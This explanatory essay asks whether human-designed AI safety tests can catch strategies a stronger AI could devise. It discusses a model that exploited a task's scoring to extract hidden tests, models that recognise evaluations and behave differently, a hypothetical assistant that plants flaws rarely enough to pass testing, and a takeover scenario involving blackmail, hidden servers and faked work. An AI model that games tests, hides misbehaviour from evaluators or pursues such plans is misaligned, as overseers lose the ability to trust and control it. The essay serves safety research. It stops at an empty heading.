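# Whether human-designed tests can catch strategies that only a superhuman AI could conceive

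## How AI systems are tested for danger

Safety testers give an AI model tasks and staged situations to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Companies that develop the most advanced models test them in-house. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research also test many of them, usually shortly before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, which tools to let it use and how closely to monitor it.

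An evaluator is the person or AI system that designs, runs and grades a test. A scenario is an artificial situation that evaluators create to see what a model does. For example, they might give the model access to a fake company's mailbox and ask it to tidy up the files. Every scenario starts with someone's idea of what might go wrong. A system that plans better than its evaluators may have dangerous options they never thought of, and it could pass every test while still being able to use them.

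### Capability tests, propensity tests and audits

Evaluators use capability tests to measure what a model can do. For example, they might give it a program with a known security flaw and see whether it can break in. They use propensity tests to measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may show while completing them.

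*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the harmless example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model may be able to calculate these averages and still choose the certain $10. Its choice reflects its appetite for risk, which an arithmetic score would not predict.

Propensity tests for danger involve higher stakes. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers at AISI built 11 environments with openings for "unsanctioned behaviour", broadly meaning actions a model takes on its own that humans would disapprove of. They varied 12 features of the situation independently, ran a range of models through many combinations, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the rate of such behaviour.

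Evaluators often test a model's capabilities first, because if it cannot do something, they don't need to test whether it would. METR (2026) focused on capabilities for roughly this reason when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It considered capabilities a more important limit than alignment on catastrophic loss of control with current models, but expected alignment, the fit between a model's aims and what its developers intend, to matter more as models improve.

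In an open-ended audit, investigators examine a model without a question set in advance. They get access to the model, and perhaps to its developer's internal records, and follow up whatever looks odd. An AI system may do much of the probing. This kind of audit depends less on a prepared list of questions, but the investigators still decide where to look and what counts as odd.

### One test from start to finish

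*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow for capability tests. Evaluators identify ways a system could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. Propensity tests follow much the same steps, but grading them takes more judgement. For example, if a company wants to give an AI assistant access to its staff records, evaluators might test whether the assistant would copy personal data to places where it does not belong.

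Evaluators begin by naming the harm they will test for, such as "unauthorised copying of data". They then have to decide what it covers, including whether a summary counts as a copy and whether it matters if a colleague rather than an outsider learns a salary. The result already depends on what the evaluators thought of at this stage, since they won't test for a harm they haven't named.

Next, the evaluators list the ways the assistant could leak the records. It could email them, upload them to a file-sharing site, paste them into a web form, or include them in a document that it had good reason to write. The evaluators base the list on experience of how people leak data, and it includes only the routes they can think of.

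Evaluators then write scenarios. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea did this jointly for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). In one scenario, an agent helps with a staff handover and has to separate useful information from sensitive data. In others, it arranges a meeting with outsiders or processes a customer's refund. These are sensible choices because much of an office assistant's work is like this. But suppose the assistant in our example would copy data only while moving a database between two servers. Evaluators who staged only handovers and refunds would never see the copying.

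Running the model is mostly mechanical, but the wording of the instructions and the number of repeats affect what turns up. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether agents disclose private data when they use software tools, running 24 sessions on each of five model configurations, 120 in all. Each combination of model, pressure and privacy policy got a single session, so the paper reports plain counts and does not fit a curve. With so few repeats, evaluators can have the right scenario and still miss a rare behaviour. More runs would fix that problem, but would not help if the evaluators had never thought of the right scenario.

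A leak can be visible in an AI system's output and still go uncounted because of how the test is graded. The main count in *The Claws in Plain Sight* covers exact copies of four protected values and leaves out values derived from the data. The researchers recognized this problem and ran a separate experiment on whether a customer's income could influence a coarser output without the figure itself appearing. *Capable but Careless* (2026) used two grading methods side by side on 117 scenarios. A program checked what the agent shared against preset lists of items it should and should not pass on, allowing for near matches. An AI judge read the scenario and the shared content and named any leaks. Such a judge can catch a paraphrase that the program would miss. It would have a harder time with an assistant that revealed a salary band through its choice of meeting times, because nobody would think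 of the calendar as shared content.

Finally, the company decides whether to give the assistant the records. If the assistant leaked nothing, the company will probably do so, on the assumption that a clean result means a low risk. That inference depends on every earlier choice, and the number of test cases can make it look stronger than it is. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has 400 cases, but these are 20 scenarios with 20 variants each, and the variants change surface details while keeping the same underlying risk. For each scenario, the designers wrote down the risky behaviour they expected.

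Coverage is the share of relevant situations or failure types that a set of tests exercises, and measuring it always requires some way of listing or sampling them. Those 400 cases cover all 20 scenarios on their own list, but nobody knows what share they cover of all the ways a model could slip out of control, because there is no complete list of those ways.

### What a set of tests can miss

A strategy, here, is a course of action by which a system could reach a goal, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A set of tests reveals a dangerous strategy only if two conditions hold. First, at least one scenario must give the model an opportunity to use the strategy. Second, the evaluators must record and grade the run in a way that lets them notice when it does. The database move fails the first condition because nobody staged the situation. The meeting times fail the second because, although the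 evaluators staged the right situation, the data left by a route that was not on their list. The coverage gap consists of all the dangerous strategies that the tests would not reveal.

This claim is weaker than "tests catch only what evaluators expect", because evaluators do catch things that their tasks were never meant to allow. On one of METR's software tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and METR detected this. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating marked as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement. The exploits had left traces that a person could read and understand, and evaluators can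 catch a strategy like that even when it surprises them.

It is harder to say how large the gap is in practice. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's evaluators name coverage as a main remaining limitation. They had tried a limited number of scenarios and targeted one very specific type of behaviour, and so "are very unlikely to have discovered all forms of relevant undesirable behaviour". When they wrote a further batch of scenarios by hand, they saw further kinds of unsanctioned behaviour. This is some evidence that the first batch left a real gap, but it doesn't indicate what a third batch would reveal.

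### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. An athlete who clears 1.80 metres can jump at least that high, but the jump does not show the athlete's limit if the bar was never raised further or the athlete wore the wrong shoes.

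Tests can badly underestimate what an AI model can do if it is tested with poor scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and working steps. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, in which a program writes past the memory reserved for it. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

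How much the limits of human evaluators matter depends on the threat. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but doubt that current tests manage it. If the system might act on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and the system may use its abilities better than any evaluator could. Proxy tasks are also a problem here, because failing one is reassuring only if the system couldn't do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. A single unanticipated way around the proxy makes that false. Evaluators can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the model further on examples of it, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that there are no examples to train on for attacks that no human has discovered.

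The argument seems right about proof but a little too strong about evidence. For some years, evaluators got usable, if fallible, upper bounds on models' abilities from tasks that were far too hard for any model, and developers relied on those bounds to justify releases. That method is now becoming less effective. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, and could not get one. It still judged the model likely unable to automate research projects spanning several weeks, relying partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post from inside METR, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached the top of Anthropic's tests for one threshold. Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that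 the model could not fully do an entry-level colleague's job. The post also estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, for comparison, would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Two other reasons why tests mislead

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model with this ability that can also deceive could appear benign in tests and behave differently afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode when their software detected a test.

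An AI system's behavior can also change once it has real power. An assistant that behaves well when it controls nothing valuable might behave badly when it runs a company's servers, and evaluators can't reasonably give it control of real servers to find out.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical coding assistant to show how much depends on assumptions of this kind. The assistant goes through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, is put to real use 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, with the goal of planting security flaws.

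- Suppose first that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever the setting. Its chance of passing is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and a clean record brings the odds that it is misaligned below 1 in 20,000.
- If it always knows a test when it meets one, it behaves for all 1,000, and the clean record carries no information.
- If it cannot tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from honest work, its best policy is to plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has roughly a 37% chance of passing, and goes on to plant about ten flaws in real use.

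In another variant, the assistant sometimes sees evidence that could only occur in real use. If it can count on seeing such evidence, it can behave perfectly until then, and extra tests do not improve the chance of catching it. This resembles a system that waits for real power before misbehaving.

The coverage gap undermines the first calculation, which assumes that the 1% applies to every kind of task. If the assistant plants flaws in only one kind, and none of the 1,000 tests is of that kind, it is certain to pass. Another 1,000 tests written from the same ideas would not change that. The assistant does not have to suspect a test or wait for anything, so more realistic scenarios would not help either, unless one happened to be of the right kind.

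### The testers' position in 2026

In July 2026, testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some of them had days to study a model before its release, where they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models were cheating more and learning to tell when they were being evaluated. He said testers had little time and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Testing had also caused incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines one at AISI that July, in which models acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

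In October, UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but in September the heads of frontier AI companies committed to hosting "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. This should ease the shortage of time and information and let evaluators see how a model behaves in its developer's daily work, including in situations that nobody staged. They would still have to recognise a dangerous strategy when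 it appeared in the records. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the more immediate concern that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

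## Why a weaker planner cannot list a stronger planner's options

Evaluators who try to foresee what a better planner might do face a problem that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an online reference entry, quotes Vinge's account and includes a later rephrasing of the general rule by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In Yudkowsky's version, a character can't be much smarter than its author, because to know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too.

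Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, applied the same idea to forecasting. He observed that writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do for people increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where minds greater than their own would begin to direct events.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Suppose a novice plays chess against a master. The novice can be almost certain of losing, but can't predict the master's next move. A novice who could predict the master's move in every position could play those moves and be as strong as the master.

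*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes how an onlooker becomes less sure of a planner's individual actions, but surer of the outcome, as the planner gets stronger. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), discuss the case of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers were not champions, so a program that contained only the moves they thought best could not have beaten him. They gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

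*Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you would expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move that you gave a 2% chance, it has probably seen something good that you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

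Uncertainty about single moves also compounds over a whole plan. Suppose you can predict Deep Blue fairly well, giving each move it actually makes a 20% chance. If you drew moves at random according to your probabilities, the chance of matching ten of its moves in a row would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Evaluators don't have to guess a dangerous plan move for move, but a fair idea of what a system might do at each step doesn't give them a list of its plans.

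Under Vingean uncertainty, evaluators can predict the result of a plan only if they know the planner's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. Evaluators of an AI system are often still trying to find out what its goal is. If they are wrong about the goal, they may be wrong about the result as well as the steps.

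### Simple games and rich domains

In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can draw against any opponent, however intelligent, because there is no better play left to discover. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. A chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice can be confident that the program won't knock the board over.

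A domain is rich, relative to the people studying it, if it is too large and irregular for them to find all the best strategies by searching, and if the rules they know don't let them exclude possibilities with certainty. Formal chess is too large for anyone to search completely, but its rules still guarantee some things, such as that a bishop can never reach a square of the other colour. Two people playing at a real table have far more options, such as distracting the opponent, bribing the referee or moving a piece while nobody is looking.

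Even tic-tac-toe is simple only if the player cannot act outside the game. In a fanciful example, Yudkowsky imagines a program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits on METR's software task were a milder case, in which the model treated the scoring system as something it could manipulate.

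Yudkowsky also notes that a system can surprise people without being more capable than they are. It might be worse overall but search a part of the domain that people find hard to search. So the coverage gap could include strategies that evaluators would never think of, even when the evaluators are better planners overall.

### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the chess argument into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

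Being able to predict a system's decisions doesn't necessarily mean being as smart as the system. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that someone could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This would take an absurdly long time and wouldn't make them a better player in the usual sense. The entry allows for this by limiting its claim to prediction "without machine aid".

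That exception is important here because testing is prediction with machine aid. Unless the model recognises the test, evaluators can learn how it acts in a situation even if they couldn't have predicted it themselves. They still have difficulty choosing the situations and understanding what they see.

The proof's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it implies only that anyone who tries to predict all of a superintelligence's decisions will get at least one wrong. That decision could be a chess move or a line in a poem, while every harmful decision remained easy to foresee. And people clearly can predict some decisions without being superintelligent. For example, anyone can tell that a superintelligence trying to win at tic-tac-toe will complete a row when it can.

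Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He claims only that people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and allows that they may forecast better than chance and often know the overall result. But he then concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility", which doesn't follow. People can sometimes know that a property holds for every action a system will take without knowing what the actions will be. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could still build it to choose only among legal ones. Establishing such a property is much harder for a system that acts in a rich domain, but that difficulty has to be argued for separately.

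The paper also suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. A comment on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, gives a counterexample. An opponent that moves at random is also impossible to predict, but the more its moves surprise you, the more confident you can be of winning. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from surprise alone that a system is more intelligent than they are.

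### Three grades of strategy

Dangerous strategies differ in how far out of the evaluator's reach they are, and this affects what could be done to catch them.

An overlooked strategy is one that the evaluator could have thought of but did not test for. The office assistant that copied staff records only while moving a database between servers used such a strategy. It is simple enough that someone who works with databases might well have suggested it, and the evaluator could have added it to the tests with one more week or one more colleague.

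An unforeseeable strategy is one that the evaluator could not have thought of but would recognise as dangerous if shown it. Suppose a coding agent makes forty small changes to six programs over several months. Each change is harmless by itself, but together they let an outsider log in to the payroll system. No reviewer could have searched every possible combination of changes to find this one. But a reviewer who is shown the sequence can check each step and see where it leads, much as a novice chess player can follow a master's winning combination they could not have found.

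A strategy is unrecognisable if an evaluator could not see its effect even when shown the plan. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool their house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without explaining it or switching one on, even clever people would not recognise it as a solution, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable if it can win with options like this. The dangerous equivalent would be a harmful plan that an evaluator reads in full and approves as harmless.

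These grades are relative to a particular evaluator, and the borders between them are blurry because what someone "could have thought of" depends on how much time, money and help they had. A strategy can also change grade. An evaluator who learns the missing fact may recognise a plan they did not understand before, and one with a good AI assistant may find strategies they could not find before.

The distinction is still useful because each kind of strategy needs a different response. Evaluators can find overlooked strategies by putting more effort into their usual methods. Something else has to search for unforeseeable strategies, but evaluators can still judge what it finds. They cannot judge unrecognisable strategies even when shown them, and may have to wait for the effects, which may be too late if the strategy is dangerous. The eleventh-century household, for example, would have believed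 in the air conditioner once the room got cold.

### Three premises

The argument that evaluators can't list all of a stronger planner's dangerous options needs three premises:

1. The domain is rich.
2. The system searches it better than its evaluators can.
3. The part that only the system can search contains harmful options.

Richness is easy to accept for an agent that can use the internet, spend money and talk to people, especially as human psychology probably still has undiscovered regularities. Richness is less obvious in domains with well-established laws. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, that no system, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. Developers can also try to make the domain less rich, for instance by cutting off internet access, but the tic-tac-toe program with the radio is a reason not to assume this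 has worked.

The argument needs only a system that searches better than its evaluators in one rich domain where it can do damage, which is much less than a superintelligence. Some critics doubt that AI could ever search so much better than people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists among the theses it opposes that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

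The premise about harm gets the least attention, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A system might find thousands of bookkeeping methods that no accountant would think of, all of them harmless. Arbital's *Context disaster* gives one reason to expect harm. A system's preferences may lead to good results while it has few options. When it becomes smarter or gains more resources, it has more options, and the one it now ranks highest may be much worse for people. The system doesn't have to be malicious or to have changed its preferences, and the earlier tests were accurate about the choices it had then.

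Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers of a general AI would have to verify what it is trying to do, because they could not verify that it would behave safely in every context. If its aims were good, unforeseen strategies would be much less of a worry. They admit that this puts the engineers in an awkward position, like that of an aircraft designer who doesn't know whether the plane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but assures everyone that it is very safe.

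### Limits set by chaos and missing data

Intelligence doesn't help with tasks that are already easy, and it helps little with tasks that are nearly impossible. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the nearly impossible tasks to argue that even a superintelligence would face low ceilings on some skills. This challenges the premise about better search, because in some parts of a domain there may be little for a better searcher to find.

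AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, people are clearly far from the best possible play. In pinball, neither a person nor an AI can plan beyond a few bounces, because the ball's motion is chaotic, which means that tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 244 million, so an error that started at the size of an atom is as large as the disks. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely would extend the prediction by only one bounce. No instrument can remove the uncertainty completely, and better reasoning can't replace the missing data.

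Some of this probably applies to people. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best physically possible copy would diverge from the original within about a second. This would make it harder to manipulate someone by simulating their response to every possible sentence. It would also rule out scenarios in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that kills everyone.

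*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that such arguments would apply equally well to human planners, who still achieve a good deal in a chaotic world. It adds that a planner can sometimes control what it can't predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the simpler point that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Even in pinball, as AI Impacts notes, a player can aim away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

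AI Impacts also rejects the strongest conclusion drawn from such limits, that humans aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligent system. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued for this on the grounds that intelligence counts for less over long time horizons. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests that charisma could explain this if it trades off against intelligence, and points out that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) also finds "very real limits to prediction" but still expects that AI could improve substantially on people.

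The objection works well against plans that depend on long chains of exact predictions about people. It does much less to limit what an AI agent might do with software, because software mostly behaves the same way each time and an attacker can practise on a copy. Even plans that involve people do not always need exact predictions, since a system that emails a link to a thousand employees doesn't need to know which one will click on it.

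### Systems near human level

Another objection is that, although a far stronger planner would escape any list, evaluators will first have years of practice on systems closer to their own level. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superhuman AI, argues along these lines, writing that in most domains AI has taken years and sometimes decades to go from doing a task at all to vastly outperforming people. *The Problem* itself argues that any pause at human level would be brief, because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and AI systems already write far faster than people. A system with the full range of human abilities would keep those advantages.

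Vinge calls a human-level mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran fast for a thousand years. On this view, speed alone would mostly help a system find strategies that people could have found with more time. Evaluators can partly make up for a model's speed by spending months on a problem it works out in an hour, as long as there aren't too many such problems. The novelist Larry Niven made a similar point about fiction, observing that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds.

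But the air conditioner example suggests that speed could do more than this. Its inventors had the same kind of brain as the people in the eleventh-century household, but they could draw on some nine hundred years of other people's discoveries. A fast system that could do its own research and run its own experiments might build up a similar lead and use it to develop some unrecognisable strategies.

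A period when AI systems are near human level would still be valuable, because evaluators could collect failures and find out which of their predictions were wrong. But the start and end of that period might be unclear, since a system can be well ahead of its evaluators in one domain and behind them in others.

### Ordinary strategies may be enough

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems would not need brilliant plans to take over. He supposes that around 2036 someone develops an AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

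If those copies worked together against people, they could use familiar methods. They could earn money by trading, recruit human allies through promises or blackmail, and have those allies rent servers that nobody else could shut down. They could also exploit security holes to appear to be working hard for the company that ran them.

This questions how much the three premises matter without disputing them. If ordinary strategies are enough for a catastrophe, evaluators have a good reason to test for the ones they know about, and a failure on those tests reveals a serious problem even without exotic scenarios. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that Karnofsky's argument assumes the AIs would coordinate fluidly across a huge population. Evaluators could also test this assumption by putting many copies of a model in one environment and seeing how well they cooperate.

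A model that passed all these tests would be safer to use than one that failed, but evaluators would still not know about the routes they hadn't thought of. A capable planner that finds one route blocked can look for another. Karnofsky offers his own routes only as examples, and warns against counting on any particular way of stopping such a population of AIs, for example by shutting down its servers.

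## Strategies built on regularities the tester does not know

A dangerous plan can depend on a fact that the people judging it don't know, as the air conditioner did when it was shown to the eleventh-century household. The fact might come from physics, mathematics or psychology. It has to hold regularly enough for a planner to rely on it, but it doesn't have to be deep.

Suppose the office assistant is allowed to copy staff records to a public server as long as it encrypts them first. Evaluators check whether it ever uploads an unencrypted file, and it never does. But if the assistant knows of a weakness in the encryption that an outsider could exploit, every upload may be a leak. The evaluators did not know of the weakness, so they had no reason to test for it, and if a scenario happened to include such an upload, the grader would mark it as good behaviour.

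People have long exploited regularities that their opponents didn't know about. In the older cases, it is now fairly clear what the defenders checked and what they didn't know.

### Hidden microphones and cipher machines

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It had a microphone inside and hung in his residence until 1952. As NSA's *Cold War* (2021) explains, Soviet operators in a van outside aimed radio waves at the office. Sound in the room moved a thin diaphragm in a metal cavity, which changed the reflected waves, and a receiver turned those changes into speech. When the beam was off, the device was almost impossible to detect.

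The Americans had reason to be suspicious, because radio operators monitoring Soviet military traffic had accidentally picked up what sounded like their own diplomats. Several sweeps of the house found nothing, according to Atlas Obscura. A sweep could look for wires, batteries or a transmitter, and the seal had none of these. The searchers didn't know that an object with no power of its own could broadcast a conversation. A technician eventually found it with equipment that howled if anything was sending out the sound of the room. The device puzzled the engineers who examined it, but they got it working, and Britain built its own version.

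During the Second World War, the US Army encrypted teletype messages with a Bell Telephone machine that it thought was secure. The Army had considered whether an enemy could recover a message from the encrypted text, but it didn't know that the machine's electrical switching gave off signals that carried the original text. A Bell engineer noticed the problem by chance, when an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped.

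According to a declassified NSA history, *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, Bell's engineers demonstrated the leak from a building about 80 feet away, across the street from an Army cipher centre in Manhattan. They recorded signals for an hour and recovered about 75% of the text within a few hours. After the war people largely forgot the problem, until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. TEMPEST became the code name for studying and preventing such leaks, which engineers now call side channels.

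### Timing attacks and Spectre

In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could find a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. In a simple version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, the computer does an extra multiplication for each 1 in the key but not for each 0, so an attacker who timed enough operations could work out the key bit by bit. Cryptographers had checked that the answers were correct and that nobody could feasibly calculate the key from them, but they had not considered the time taken as part of the output.

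In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a private key from a web server on a local network by timing its responses to a little over a million queries. Many engineers had thought that timing attacks threatened only simple devices such as smartcards, because a busy server's timings would be too noisy.

Spectre, which Kocher and others published in January 2018, is a more elaborate attack of this kind. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Chip designers checked that a program then continued as if the wrong guess had never happened. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can detect them by timing later reads. An attacker who provokes particular wrong guesses can make a program expose secret data.

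Processors had worked like this for about two decades, and engineers knew about both the guessing and the timing of caches, but they had not connected the two. Researchers have kept finding new variants since, so learning of the connection evidently did not show them all of its consequences.

### The attack that the designers of DES kept secret

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Outside experts complained that its 56-bit key was too short. They also worried about the S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the data, because nobody would fully explain how IBM had chosen them, and some suspected a backdoor.

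In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Some output differences are more common than they would be in a perfect cipher, where all would be about equally likely, and this gives information about the key. The method badly damaged several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and became much weaker if its S-boxes were swapped for random ones.

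Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained why in 1994. The team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it, then kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA. For about 16 years, academic cryptographers tested ciphers without a technique that the designers of DES already knew. The academics could see that the S-boxes were not random, but they couldn't tell that the pattern was a defence.

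The designers also missed a weakness in DES. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which uses simple equations that hold slightly more or less than half the time, and the S-boxes were not particularly strong against it. The following year he used it to recover a DES key in about 50 days with 12 workstations.

### Evolved circuits

In these cases a person found the useful fact, but a machine search can find one without understanding it. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex showed this in 1996 with a chip that software could rewire. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A program tried 50 random designs on the real chip and scored each only on how well its output voltage separated the two tones. It then made new designs by combining and mutating the better ones, and tested those the same way.

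After about 5,000 generations, a circuit did this almost perfectly using an area of just 100 logic cells. It had no clock to measure time with, which an engineer would normally consider essential. Thompson held cells at a constant value, one after another, to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but a few with no connected path to the output did, so they must have been affecting it through some physical property of the chip that the wiring diagram left out. The circuit also became unreliable outside a temperature range of about 10 °C. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of its behaviour, though not every detail.

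In 2002, Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from transistors and programmable switches. The search rewarded the right kind of output but did not check where it came from. Some of the successful circuits were radios that used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified emissions from nearby computers instead of generating their own signal. The researchers discovered this by tracing the signal to its source.

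A simulation would have prevented both results, because it would have contained only the physics its programmers put in. Simulations are still not better tests, since a circuit can exploit the missing physics once someone builds it. Thompson went on to evolve circuits on several chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that the search could not rely on the quirks of one chip. Evaluators can use the same method to expose hidden dependencies, but only on conditions they know how to vary. Bird and Layzell, for example, would have had to think of varying the nearby computers.

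### Patterns in medical images

Machine learning can find regularities that experts have missed in data they have looked at for years. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Given a photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that retinal photographs showed a patient's sex.

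Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) identified some features such a network might use. They studied maps of the image regions that influenced their own network, listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and tested them on fresh data. Nine looked real on one dataset and five held up on another. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer on average and had more branches. The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and did much better after it.

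How networks detect race in X-rays has been harder to explain. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting race from body mass index alone scored only 0.55, and other obvious explanations fell short. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person couldn't tell they were X-rays. William Lotter (2024) showed that some of the signal came from how technicians took and processed the images.

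An evaluator testing whether a diagnostic system treats racial groups differently might remove race from the patient's file and assume that the system can no longer use it. Before 2022, even a careful radiologist would probably have accepted that test.

### Image features people do not notice

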